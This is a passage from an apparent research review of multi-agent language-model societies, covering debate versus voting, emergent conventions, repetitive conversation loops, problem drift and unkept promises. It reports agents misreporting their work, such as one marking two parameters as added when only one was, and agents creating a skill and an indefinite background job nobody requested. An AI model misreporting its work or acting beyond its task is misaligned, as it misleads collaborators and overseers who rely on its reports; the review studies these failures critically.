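Voting without debate did best for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. Three GPT-4 agents showed much the same pattern on four of the question sets, with small differences. *The Cost of Consensus* similarly found that debate was less accurate than letting agents revise their answers alone.

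For Qwen, voting's advantage over debate comes entirely from the two sets of maths questions. On the other five sets, two rounds of debate scored slightly higher, at about 70 per cent against 69 for voting. Debate also beat voting by about two points on medical questions when agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist. Debate may therefore help a little on some kinds of question, but each set has only a few hundred questions, so a gap of one or two points could be chance.

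The evidence for the martingale is weaker than the evidence for voting. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy across five rounds as essentially flat. It was on most question sets, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49 to 40 per cent. The curves also start at round 1, apparently after the first exchange, so they would miss any drop during that exchange. A single Qwen agent scored 81 per cent on arithmetic, while the five agents in the debate averaged 54 per cent at round 1. A martingale wouldn't produce such a drop. Something outside the martingale model must have caused it, perhaps the longer prompts that gave Ministral trouble in *The Cost of Consensus*.

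### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem applies when an agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents it hears. This condition holds for identical agents that all hear one another. It can fail when agents in a line or ring hear only their neighbours, because each agent then hears a different sample of answers. It can also fail when the agents run on different models. In a mixed group, weak agents gain accuracy on average from hearing stronger ones, while strong agents lose accuracy. If all the agents hear one another and are equally firm in their beliefs, these gains and losses cancel out, so the group's average accuracy still doesn't change.

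A more important assumption is that a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one. Every answer adds one ball, however good the argument behind it. If agents could recognise a sound argument, right answers would add more balls and accuracy would rise over the debate. Choi and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this by fixing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, which is possible only when the correct answers are already known. Qwen's average accuracy after five rounds rose to 83 per cent, well above the result for voting.

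Their practical substitutes use the majority's answer in place of the truth. In one, an agent that agrees with the majority keeps its answer, and in the other, every agent adopts the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both raised the two-round average from about 73 per cent with ordinary debate to 76 per cent, still slightly below a vote with no debate, so they probably only preserved the result of the first vote.

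The model also has no environment. In a simulated town, Dee could walk to the river, test the ground, and report information that the others could not produce through discussion. The theorem is about groups whose members can learn only from one another's answers. This describes most debates well, and some meetings in longer-running societies.

### Conventions that nobody chose

In some tasks, the only goal is to agree. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied one such task, the naming game. At each step, two of 24 agents met and each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings but didn't know it belonged to a larger group.

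Groups of agents reached a convention with all four models tested, meaning that every agent in the group used the same letter. With three of the models, this took at most 15 rounds, and each agent had about two meetings per round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached a convention. Because the agents' goal was to match, their agreement counts as progress.

When the list contained the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly picked A on their first turn. Without A on the list, individual Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents showed no significant preference among the letters, yet their groups still chose some letters far more often than others. This bias must have come from the way agents responded to their early successes and failures, so it wouldn't have shown up in a test of one agent.

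In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with pairs of words such as "her" and "his". To simulate very large groups, they recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then ran the game from those records. Interaction sometimes created a preference that individual agents lacked, sometimes strengthened their existing preference, and sometimes reversed it. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay". Groups running on Qwen and Phi-4 converged on "her", and groups running on GPT-4o and Llama converged on "his", although individual agents had almost identical preferences across the models.

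Larger groups were also more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached a consensus chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests a system with five agents and then deploys it with 500 may therefore get a different consensus, and get it very consistently. In this game, identical answers across repeated runs reflect only the model's reaction to its own history, though they can look reassuring.

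These results seem to conflict with those of De Marzo and colleagues, whose larger groups found it harder to agree, but the tasks are quite different. Agents in the naming game have memories, earn points for matching and meet one partner at a time. In the majority-force experiments, they had no memory or reward and read a list of everyone. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, show how much such details can matter. In their simulations of simple rule-following agents, groups of any size reached consensus when each agent could sample the whole population. When agents could sample only their neighbours on a ring, groups of more than about 30 got stuck in separate camps.

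### Agreement before anyone speaks

Copies of one model may agree without influencing one another because they start with the same tendencies. If an agent asked alone would approve a plan 90 per cent of the time, ten copies voting independently will cast about 90 per cent of their votes in favour and will be unanimous about a third of the time. A reader might mistake this agreement for the result of persuasion or pressure. Shared tendencies may account for part of the 98 per cent approval rate in Emergence World's Claude town, and collecting private answers before any discussion would show how much.

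Shared starting beliefs can also be helpful. In an early study from 2023, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues simulated networks of agents that discussed factual topics such as climate change. The agents tended to converge on the scientifically accurate view, but the discussion contributed little to this, largely because the underlying model already favoured that view. Their opinions stayed divided only when the prompts told them to favour information that confirmed what they already believed.

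Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried to separate shared beliefs from influence in the naming game. In his first version, every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and conventions appeared with hardly any negotiation. He then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Seven of eight models still reached conventions but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer reached them reliably. Much of the early agreement therefore came from agents reacting the same way to the same list. The shuffled version also changed how the program handled unreadable replies, which it had previously counted as votes for the first name, so list order may not explain the whole difference. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so a shared list order can't explain their conventions.

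Influence can reduce the number of independent opinions even when agents start with different information. In another of Wu and Xiao's rule-based simulations, larger groups were more accurate when agents judged independently. When each agent could see earlier agents' choices, the group contained only about four independent signals, however large it was, and its accuracy levelled off at 69 per cent. This happened because once a few early choices agree, later agents follow them and stop revealing what they know themselves. That mechanism is more general, but the number four may not carry over to language models, since these agents followed fixed rules.

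Language-model agents may also respond to how a harness reports a majority. Wu and Xiao asked agents whether to share money with a partner whom others had reported for keeping it. When the prompt gave only the number of reports, population size had no detectable effect on the agents' decisions. When it also gave the percentage, population size did affect them. An agent told that "five residents support the plan" might therefore react much the same in a town of ten as in a town of a thousand. If so, the majority force depends partly on the prompt and not just on the model.

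### Do human groups behave the same way?

People also form conventions in the naming game and follow majorities. To support the claim that agents coordinate "beyond human scale", De Marzo and colleagues compare their critical sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many personal relationships a person can maintain, which they put at about 200. These numbers measure different things, because the agents had no relationships and only read a list. No group of people did the same task, so we don't know whether 1,000 people shown the same list would do better or worse.

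Bin Tareaf's benchmark makes a more direct comparison by running twelve open-weight models through games with published human results. In one game, which measures cooperation over time, four players receive 20 points each in every round and decide how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so the group receives 1.6 points but the contributor loses 0.6. Human groups typically start by contributing about half of their points and then give less over the rounds, partly because people cut back when others don't contribute their share.

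In the first round, eight of the eleven models with usable results contributed about as much as people do, but by the end of the game none did. The agents resembled people only before they had experience of one another, when they could most easily have been repeating accounts of such experiments from their training data. This is a reason not to assume that a society of agents will correct itself as human groups sometimes do, for instance by withdrawing support from members who promise a lot and contribute little.

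Some of the apparent cooperation may not have been a response to other agents. In a separate two-player game, reversing the order in which the two actions were listed reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. A researcher who had tried only the first order would probably have described those agents as unusually trusting. The models tested were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the order.

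## Why do conversations between models start to repeat themselves?

Conversations between models repeat themselves mainly because each message becomes part of the input for the next, and language models tend to continue the patterns in their input. If no new input comes from outside the conversation and neither agent is responsible for ending it, a few polite messages can start a loop. This can happen even if the agents never disagreed, so it doesn't require either one to give way.

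### How thanks lead to more thanks

Suppose Ana and Bo have agreed on a site for their bridge, and their harness prompts each agent to reply whenever a message arrives. In turn 1, Ana confirms the site and thanks Bo for his help. Bo thanks her and confirms that he agrees. In turn 3, Ana writes that she appreciates his confirmation and looks forward to working with him, and Bo replies with much the same thing. In turn 5, Ana repeats her message from turn 3 almost word for word, and in turn 6 Bo repeats his from turn 4.

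Only the first two messages contained any information. By the fifth turn, Ana's context ends with four messages of thanks and confirmation, so another one is the most likely continuation. A model's dependence on text that it or its partner has already produced is called self-conditioning. The harness keeps prompting the agents for replies, but neither has gone to look at the river, so they have no new facts about it to add.

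Even a small chance of stopping can greatly shorten an exchange of thanks. If an agent answers thanks with more thanks 90 per cent of the time and otherwise does something else, the chain lasts ten messages on average. At 99 per cent it lasts 100, and at 100 per cent it lasts until the budget runs out. Self-conditioning can raise the percentage as the thanks accumulate.

A very similar loop occurred in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026), where two agents were planning a team activity. After the researchers removed a training reward for not repeating earlier messages, the agents alternated the same two messages of thanks from turn 14 to turn 19. With the reward in place, they decided to send round a poll, outlined an agenda and finished within 12 turns. These are two illustrative conversations, so they don't show how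 often such loops occur.

Li and colleagues observed endless message loops in CAMEL in 2023, and HurumoAI's two-hour discussion of a company outing may have been similar. Agents on Moltbook rarely answered one another, so most of the repetition there needs another explanation.

Models can start to repeat themselves even without instructions to be polite. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models of similar size responded to each other from a variety of opening sentences, without system instructions or shared memory. Many of the conversations still became repetitive. The researchers capped each output at 50 tokens, which often cut it off mid-sentence, and they note that longer outputs might change the pattern.

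### Semantic collapse

In the largest study of models talking only to one another, *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) put three copies of a model in a conversation with no topic, roles or goal. The agents spoke in random order and could draw on recent messages and a searchable memory of earlier ones. In the main experiment, they ran three 1,000-round conversations for each of five models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3, Phi-4, GPT-4-mini and GPT-5.6 Terra.

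The researchers cut each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and converted each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two blocks is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their embeddings. This distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

| Measure | What it captures | Result |
|---|---|---|
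| Vocabulary | Different words used so far | Kept growing |
| Distance from the start | How far a block is from the first block | Levelled off, averaging 0.19 over the last 500 rounds |
| Distance between runs | How far apart separate runs of one model are at the same point | Stayed low |
| Vendi score | How varied the messages within a stretch of text are | Fell by 0.02 |

Kong and colleagues use the term "semantic collapse" for this pattern, in which the agents keep using new words but cover a limited range of meaning. "Collapse" is a strong word for it, because the Vendi score, the most direct measure of narrowing, fell only slightly. The difference from human discussion was much larger than that fall. Human threads on six Reddit topics scored 0.31 higher than the models' conversations on a version of the same measure. This suggests that the models' conversations were narrow almost from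 the beginning. Reddit users can also bring in news and personal experience, which the agents couldn't.

There is better evidence of growing repetition from a compression test. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated text with references to its earlier appearance. If H is the conversation so far, W is a new block and C is compressed size, the researchers calculate:

R = (size of W) / (C(H followed by W) − C(H))

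If a block of 10,000 bytes adds only 2,500 bytes to the compressed file, R is 4. From early to late blocks, R rose by a mean of 4.1 and a median of 2.6, so later messages increasingly repeated earlier ones. A model's general style could explain some of this. But earlier messages from the same run also predicted a block better than messages from another run of the same model, and this advantage grew over time, though only slightly.

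Another of the study's results is less convincing. Of the words used in the first 40 rounds, about 92 per cent of the most common were still in use at the end of 200 rounds, compared with 17 per cent of the least common. But a word that agents use once every 40 rounds on average has only about a 22 per cent chance of appearing in any given ten rounds, even if their habits never change, so the result doesn't show that the agents were losing rare words.

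### What the researchers tried against it

Kong and colleagues tested thirteen kinds of intervention, mostly in runs of 200 rounds, and none reliably produced a wider range of coherent conversation. They varied the randomness of word choice, the length of messages, the prompts, the number of agents and the software framework. They also removed the agents' memory or changed how it selected old messages, mixed different models, and used versions with fewer safety restrictions. The other interventions were a decoding method that avoids repetition, a method for reducing sycophancy inside the model, training for diversity, and random disturbances every 30 rounds.

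Some interventions increased variety, but not in a useful way. Raising the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. This is likely because the output was close to gibberish from the first block, and blocks of gibberish resemble one another. Training for diversity made separate runs differ, but only because each run repeated different nonsense.

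These thirteen failures are weaker evidence than they may seem. Most conditions had only three runs per model, so the study could easily have missed useful effects. Moving Phi-4 to AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, raised its distance from the start by 0.20, as much as the average distance in the main experiment, but with so few runs the increase wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). The random disturbances were also a poor substitute for useful information, because agents may simply ignore noise, whereas they could discuss something like a peer's measurement of a river's depth.

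### Copying inside the model

Induction heads, a known mechanism in language models, could help produce these loops. An induction head is a small component that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and makes the word that followed it more likely to come next. If "thank you for your partnership" appeared earlier in the conversation, an induction head makes "partnership" more likely the next time "thank you for your" appears.

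Kong and colleagues looked for this by feeding transcripts through Llama 3 8B and recording its internal activity. They examined 759 places where a word had already appeared with more than one continuation. The most common earlier continuation was the model's top prediction in 61 per cent of cases. On average, it scored 3.92 higher than the alternatives, which makes it about 50 times as likely (e^3.92 ≈ 50).

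Part of that preference may come from ordinary English usage rather than from the conversation. For example, "you" is the most common word after "thank" in many transcripts because it is in English generally. The induction heads did pay more attention to places where the usual continuation had appeared, and this increased slightly over the conversation. But the researchers didn't switch the heads off to see whether the repetition stopped, so the evidence shows that copying occurs but not how much of the collapse it causes.

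### The argument from information theory

Kong and colleagues also compare their results to theorems about closed systems. Suppose that a conversation starts in state S₀ and that each later state depends only on the one before it. The data processing inequality then guarantees that:

I(S₀; Sₜ₊₁) ≤ I(S₀; Sₜ)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one state from another. A later state can't contain more information about the opening than an earlier one, because a detail lost along the way can't be recovered.

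The second part of the argument needs stronger assumptions: the rule for getting from one state to the next must stay the same, and the process must eventually forget where it began. The variety of the output, measured by its entropy H, may then approach a fixed level H* at a rate γ:

Hₜ ≈ H* + (H₀ − H*)e^(−γt)

Neither formula implies that a conversation must become repetitive. Later tosses of a coin give no information about the first toss, yet they are just as varied as earlier ones. In the second formula, variety increases if H* is higher than H₀. The agents in this study also stored their messages and retrieved them later, so the state of the conversation has to include that store. As long as the store contains the opening messages, the state hasn't lost any information about them.

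The researchers present the theorems as analogies and don't claim that they prove collapse is unavoidable. They used the theorems to choose a curve that rises and then levels off. When fitted to the first 50 rounds of a 1,000-round conversation, the curve predicted the distance from the start in the last 50 rounds with an average error of 0.06. This is reasonable evidence that the conversations settle early. But many processes level off like this, and the researchers don't compare the curve with a simpler forecast, such as assuming the distance stays the same after round 50.

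### Does anyone have to give way?

Two of the tests give direct evidence on whether sycophancy causes the repetition. In one, Kong and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3 8B, which cut its bias towards compliance by 58 per cent, but the conversations didn't become noticeably more varied. In the other, a single model continued from its own output, with no other agent to please, and its distance from the start rose and levelled off in the same way.

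The first test used one small model and three runs, so sycophancy may still contribute in other settings. An agreeable model may also be more likely to send the first unnecessary message of thanks. But the second test shows that levelling off can happen without a partner.

The distinction matters when a researcher tries to find out why a group stalled. If someone asked Ana and Bo privately about the bridge site, both would give the answer they gave in public. Comparing their private and public answers would therefore not reveal that they had used their whole budget thanking each other. Two agents can also loop while disagreeing, by restating opposite positions, so a high level of repetition in a transcript doesn't show whether the agents agree.

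### Gratitude, silence and 2,725 spirals

The best-known conversations of this kind took place between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described them in the model's 2025 system card, a document about its safety and behaviour. The researchers gave the copies minimal prompts, such as one telling them that they had complete freedom.

In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or messages that did little more than describe silence. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor (an attractor is a state that a system tends to move towards). The company reports that nobody intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

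Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each:

| Word or emoji | Conversations containing it | Average uses | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 100% | 95.7 | 553 |
| "eternal" | 99.5% | 53.8 | 342 |
| "love" | 95% | 52.8 | 411 |
| Folded hands | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
| Spiral | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

One conversation contained 2,725 spirals, about nine-tenths of the total across 200 conversations. It alone adds 13.6 to the average, so the average doesn't represent a typical conversation. Nearly all the conversations used the shared vocabulary, but the most extreme repetition was rare.

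When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the spiritual phase, so that phase depended on the conversation continuing after a natural end.

These copies had no task, so they had no work to neglect. But the state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of Anthropic's automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. In the published example, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behaviour, and Claude moved from planning a criminal network to Buddhist phrases. The same drift would stop work on an ordinary project, and the overnight chats between the two agents in Anthropic's shop look very much like it.

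### Do other models end up in the same place?

Some conversations between models do start to repeat themselves. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted conversations into six phases, from initialization to spiritual convergence and finally "symbolic compression". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached the last two phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the fixed judge that assigned the phases, so it was both tested and scoring. The scale places spiritual material at the end by design, which may make other endings harder to see.

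*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) provides evidence of other endings. It scored how emotionally neutral each model's language was early and late in conversations:

| Model | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.86 |

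Four models became more emotional and two became less so. Kong and colleagues found a similar split: GPT-5.6 Luna became more detached, while three other models became warmer. A simple classifier trained on short conversations still identified which of five models had written a given round 97 per cent of the time in the 1,000-round runs. Closed conversations therefore seem to settle into habits particular to the model, and effusive gratitude is only one of them. Searching transcripts for thanks and compliments would miss a loop of dry status reports.

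### A conversation that lasted nine days

A conversation can also continue for days without becoming repetitive. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, gave agents email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines, then spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One exchange between two agents, Ash and Flux, lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

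The researchers created this loop on purpose, though people sometimes cite it as accidental. A person who was not the agents' owner told each agent to reply to every message from the other with its thoughts and a follow-up question, and they did. In an earlier incident, a person had been prompting the agents every few messages, but the exchange looked like a spontaneous loop and alarmed the owner into shutting one of the agents down.

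The nine-day conversation also developed beyond an endless exchange of pleasantries. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and turned it into a reusable skill, and Flux scheduled a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. Nobody had asked for any of this, so it wasted resources, but the nine days of talk used fairly few tokens, about as many as two or three of the ten-agent debates in *The Cost of Consensus*.

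Other attempts to start a loop ended sooner. When someone asked Ash to compare notes with Flux, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code for comparison. Flux cleared up the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes. These agents could evidently stop talking when their instructions allowed it.

### How extra turns spoil a good answer

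Repetition wastes time without changing a group's answer, but continuing a conversation after agreement can also make the answer worse. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) show this in *Stay Focused* and call it problem drift. In their main experiment, three agents running on Llama 3.1 70B debated each problem for seven turns and voted on a solution after each turn. In 99 per cent of debates, the agents first reached agreement within two turns, so they usually had at least five left.

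The researchers scored each turn's solution from 0 to 1 and subtracted the previous turn's score:

FOCUSᵣ = scoreᵣ − scoreᵣ₋₁

A debate drifts when these changes add up to less than zero. If the agents have the right answer for three turns and then switch to a wrong one, the total is −1. A debate recovers if its score later returns to at least its earlier level.

| Task | Better at turn 7 than at turn 1 | Worse |
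|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.2% | 69.9% |
| Summarising news articles | 37.9% | 54.1% |
| Following detailed instructions | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| Difficult exam questions | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Questions needing several steps of reasoning | 3.7% | 5.8% |

The high drift figures for translation and summarising mostly reflect small changes. The researchers scored these texts by their similarity to a reference text and counted any fall in the score as drift, but a reworded translation can score lower and still be good. Fewer debates drifted on the exam questions, but each one that did went from a right answer to a wrong one. Of the 1,119 debates on these questions, 97 ended worse and 45 ended better, a net loss of 4.6 percentage points.

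About 9 per cent of drifting debates about translations recovered, compared with 45 per cent of those about ethics. Further discussion therefore sometimes corrects the drift, but not reliably.

Eight people examined excerpts from 170 drifting debates to find out what had gone wrong. They found a lack of progress in 60, a category that includes repetition, circular discussion and unproductive disagreement. They found low-quality feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43, and an excerpt could have several problems. Excessive agreement and excessive criticism both counted as low-quality feedback, so the figures don't measure how often sycophancy was involved. The reviewers also saw only the turn in which the answer got worse and the one before it, which would have made longer loops hard to spot.

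Becker and colleagues note that a lack of progress can't lower a score unless an agent changes the answer. They attribute the drop to agents who have already agreed and, with nothing new to add, start proposing small changes, some of which do harm. For example, if Ana and Bo have settled on firm ground for their bridge but the harness keeps prompting them for another message, one of them may eventually suggest moving it a few metres.

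## Why do promises between agents not become actions?

Agents break promises when they decide what to say separately from what to do, or when they record a promised action as done without doing it. Even a kept promise achieves little if the other agent ignores it. Agents with clear tasks break promises too, but some researchers suspect that idle societies stall because they have no task worth coordinating around, which may explain some of the idleness.

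### "Sure thing!"

In 2024, the company Altera ran societies of 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the game Minecraft. The models behind them are long out of date, but Ahn, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Project Sid*, describe the gap between speech and action clearly. They use an invented example with two agents, Abby and Bob:

1. Bob asks Abby to give him a pickaxe.
2. The module that writes Abby's messages replies, "Sure thing!"
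3. A separate module that chooses her actions sends her off to explore.
4. Bob acts as if he had a pickaxe and tries to mine with it.

Each module makes a reasonable choice on its own, but nothing makes the two choices match, so Abby misleads Bob without planning to. Bob wastes his time, and he may also tell other agents that he has a pickaxe, which can spread the error beyond the pair.

A false statement can also mislead the agent that made it. In another example from Ahn and colleagues, someone asks a villager what he is eating, and he answers "a bagel" although he is eating nothing. The answer becomes part of his later prompts, and he concludes that he no longer needs to find food. In the same way, Abby could come to believe she had already given Bob the pickaxe.

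### One decision for speech and action

Altera's remedy was a module called the cognitive controller, which makes the agent's high-level decisions. It receives filtered information from the other modules, chooses an intention and sends it to the speech and action modules. If the controller decides that Abby will explore, her speech module should turn Bob down.

Robert Yang, Altera's chief executive, told Mitchell (2025) in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* that players found it extremely frustrating when an agent said yes and then did nothing, and that they loved it when the agent kept its word. This is only an impression, though about half a million people had played with the company's agents by then. Ahn and colleagues didn't test the controller's effect, since even the stripped-down agents they used for comparison had it, and they don't report how many promises their agents kept.

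The remedy also works best for promises that an agent can keep immediately. Where speaking uses up a turn, as in Emergence World, an agent that says "Sure thing!" has to hand over the pickaxe on a later turn, after reading new messages and making a new decision. A single decision module doesn't guarantee that that decision will match the promise.

A promise is also a prediction about the agent's own behaviour, and agents may be bad at predicting themselves. Yang described a test in which researchers run the same simulation twice with the randomness switched off. In the second run, they ask an agent what it is about to do and compare its answer with what it did in the first. According to Yang, the answer can be wrong because the model answering can't work out what the agent will do next. But the question also changes the agent's context, so some mismatches might come from the interruption.

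Altera's agents did turn some collective decisions into action. In one experiment, a law required 25 agents to put 20 per cent of their possessions into a community chest. They deposited roughly that much, although no agent was assigned to enforce the law. In one run they voted to lower the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and deposits fell to 9 per cent. When the researchers blocked such amendments, deposits stayed the same.

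This is good evidence that an agreement can change what agents do, because the researchers measured deposits rather than statements. The timing probably helped, since the agents received a signal at the start of each tax period and had 20 seconds to pay. Bo gets no such reminder after he promises to bring ten planks to the bridge.

### What the item counts measure

Ahn and colleagues also tested a module called action awareness, which compares the expected result of an agent's action with the observed result. With it, an agent can detect, for instance, that it tried to make a pickaxe and still doesn't have one.

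The researchers started 25 agents with nothing and told them to explore and gather items. With all modules, the agents collected an average of 17 different items in 30 minutes. Some found fewer than 5, and the best found 30 to 40. Agents without action awareness collected fewer, but the researchers show the difference only in a chart and don't state its size.

The result supports the idea that agents do better when they check what their actions achieved. It doesn't measure group progress, because the researchers placed the agents too far apart to interact, so no agent could make a promise to another or rely on one. The same is true of a longer run, in which 49 agents working separately found a combined total of about 320 different items, a third of all those in the game.

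In the group experiments, thirty agents shared the goal of creating an efficient village and took on roles such as farmer, miner and guard. Their actions mostly fitted these roles. Guards made fences, for example, and farmers gathered seeds and prepared the land. The agents' goals and actions were therefore broadly consistent, but the researchers didn't check whether agents kept individual promises or report whether the village became more efficient. The researchers also told the agents in their prompts that they couldn't build, which must have limited what they could do for a village.

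### Two programmers and one program

Promises are easier to check in software, because a promised piece of code is either there or not. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks in which two agents must each add a different feature to the same open-source program. The agents work on separate copies of the code, so neither can see what the other has written, but they can message each other at any time. A script then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features.

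For comparison, a single agent wrote both features in one condition, and two agents worked without being able to talk to each other in another. The table shows the share of tasks in which both features worked. The single-agent figures are the published counts divided by 652.

| Model | One agent | Two agents, talking | Two agents, not talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
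| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Two agents did worse than one with every model, even though each member of a pair could take up to 100 actions. Khatua and colleagues report the drop in performance as 30 per cent on average in their summary, about half for the leading models in their main text, and 41 per cent after adjusting for difficulty. Their raw counts, 1,039 successes for single agents and 558 for pairs that talked, give a drop of 46 per cent. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may work together better.

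Pairs that couldn't exchange any promises did about as badly as pairs that could, so broken promises can't be the main reason pairs did worse than a single agent. The single agent had the advantage of seeing all the code as it wrote it. Broken promises are more relevant to why talking didn't help the pairs catch up.

Agents spent as much as 20 per cent of their steps on messages, divided roughly equally between plans, questions and updates. This probably didn't leave them too few steps for the work, since the researchers found that a higher limit on actions didn't improve results. Some of the messages were compulsory, because the prompt required every agent to send a final status update before it stopped.

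The messages did help agents avoid conflicting edits. As a result, with an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20 per cent of tasks when they could talk and 14 per cent when they couldn't. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added software that resolves conflicting edits, for example by keeping both versions. I think the headline result is slightly unfair to the agents, because their messages solved a real problem, even if a simple program could solve it with less computation.

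Talk was less useful for deciding what the code should do. In one failed task, two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. One agent reported the wrong default value for a setting, and neither noticed the error.

### Promises that agents broke or ignored

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and gave each a main cause:

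| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An agent explained its work clearly, but its partner acted as if that work didn't exist | 42% |
| Commitment | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or the pair never made an agreement they could check | 32% |
| Communication | Agents left questions unanswered or didn't share what they knew | 26% |

In one case, an agent promised to add two parameters to a function and later reported, with a tick, that it had added both. The merged code contained only one of them, and the tests failed. The agent's partner couldn't check the code beforehand because it had no access to the agent's copy. This closely resembles the bagel example, except that the false report misled a partner who was relying on it.

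Misread promises were more common than broken ones. In one run, an agent announced that it was adding a new data type and warned its partner that a second copy would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the first agent's type. The partner's incorrect version survived the merge, so the pair failed even though the first agent had kept its promise.

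The 32 per cent figure represents 16 runs and is a share of failures, not of promises. The study doesn't report how many promises agents made and kept, so we can't tell how often they break them. Missing code isn't always evidence of a broken promise. In another published example, one agent's code vanished because its partner had rewritten the same part of the file, and the merge reported no conflict. To distinguish broken promises from overwritten code, a researcher has to look at each agent's own changes before the merge.

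Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents ignore clear messages from their partners because developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify. That distrust is sensible with users but unhelpful with a colleague whose work the agent can't see. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, and it doesn't fit well with other cases, such as the AI Village, where an empty file led agents to believe that a contact list of 93 people existed. A simpler possibility is that an agent gives more weight to what it can see. The programmer could see its own copy of the code, which lacked its partner's changes, and the Village agents could see a file with the right name.

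On 46 easier tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some of this decline may have occurred because larger groups had more features that all had to work. If each extra agent added one such feature, and every feature had the same independent chance of working, success would fall from 68.6 to about 57 and then 47 per cent. The actual results were lower, so the larger groups probably did have extra trouble coordinating, but less than the raw figures suggest.

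### When agents share information but can't combine it

Agents can also deliver what they promised and still fail as a group. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided the data for 30 kinds of calculation among 2 to 100 agents. In the simplest tasks, each agent had part of a list of numbers and the group had to find, say, the largest number in the list. In the hardest, such as sorting the list, any agent might need data from any other. The group succeeded only if every agent submitted the right answer.

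The researchers tested three openly available models in 1,620 runs. Average success was 36.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B and 8.2 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. They also gave a single agent all the data. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Number of agents | Easiest tasks: one agent with all the data | Easiest tasks: group | Hardest tasks: one agent with all the data | Hardest tasks: group |
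|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% | 51.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

The groups always did worse than a single agent that had all the data. But the amount of data grew with the number of agents, and the single agent's results also fell steeply. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to coordination rather than difficulty. This is fair when comparing the groups with the single agent, but it doesn't explain most of the decline on the easiest tasks as the number of agents grew.

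The exact sizes are also uncertain, because the figures for pairs average 62 per cent across the three levels of difficulty, but another table in the paper gives 34 per cent for what should be the same runs. If the lower figure is right, the groups lost even more.

The study's main conclusion is that agents gather the information they need but can't combine it. The evidence for this is mixed. In 86 runs, agents did fail this way, calculating the wrong answer after receiving all the data. One group submitted 619 instead of 620. More often, in 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had gathered enough information. In one run with 100 agents, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of them. Agents finished with different answers in 90 runs, some of which also had one of the other problems.

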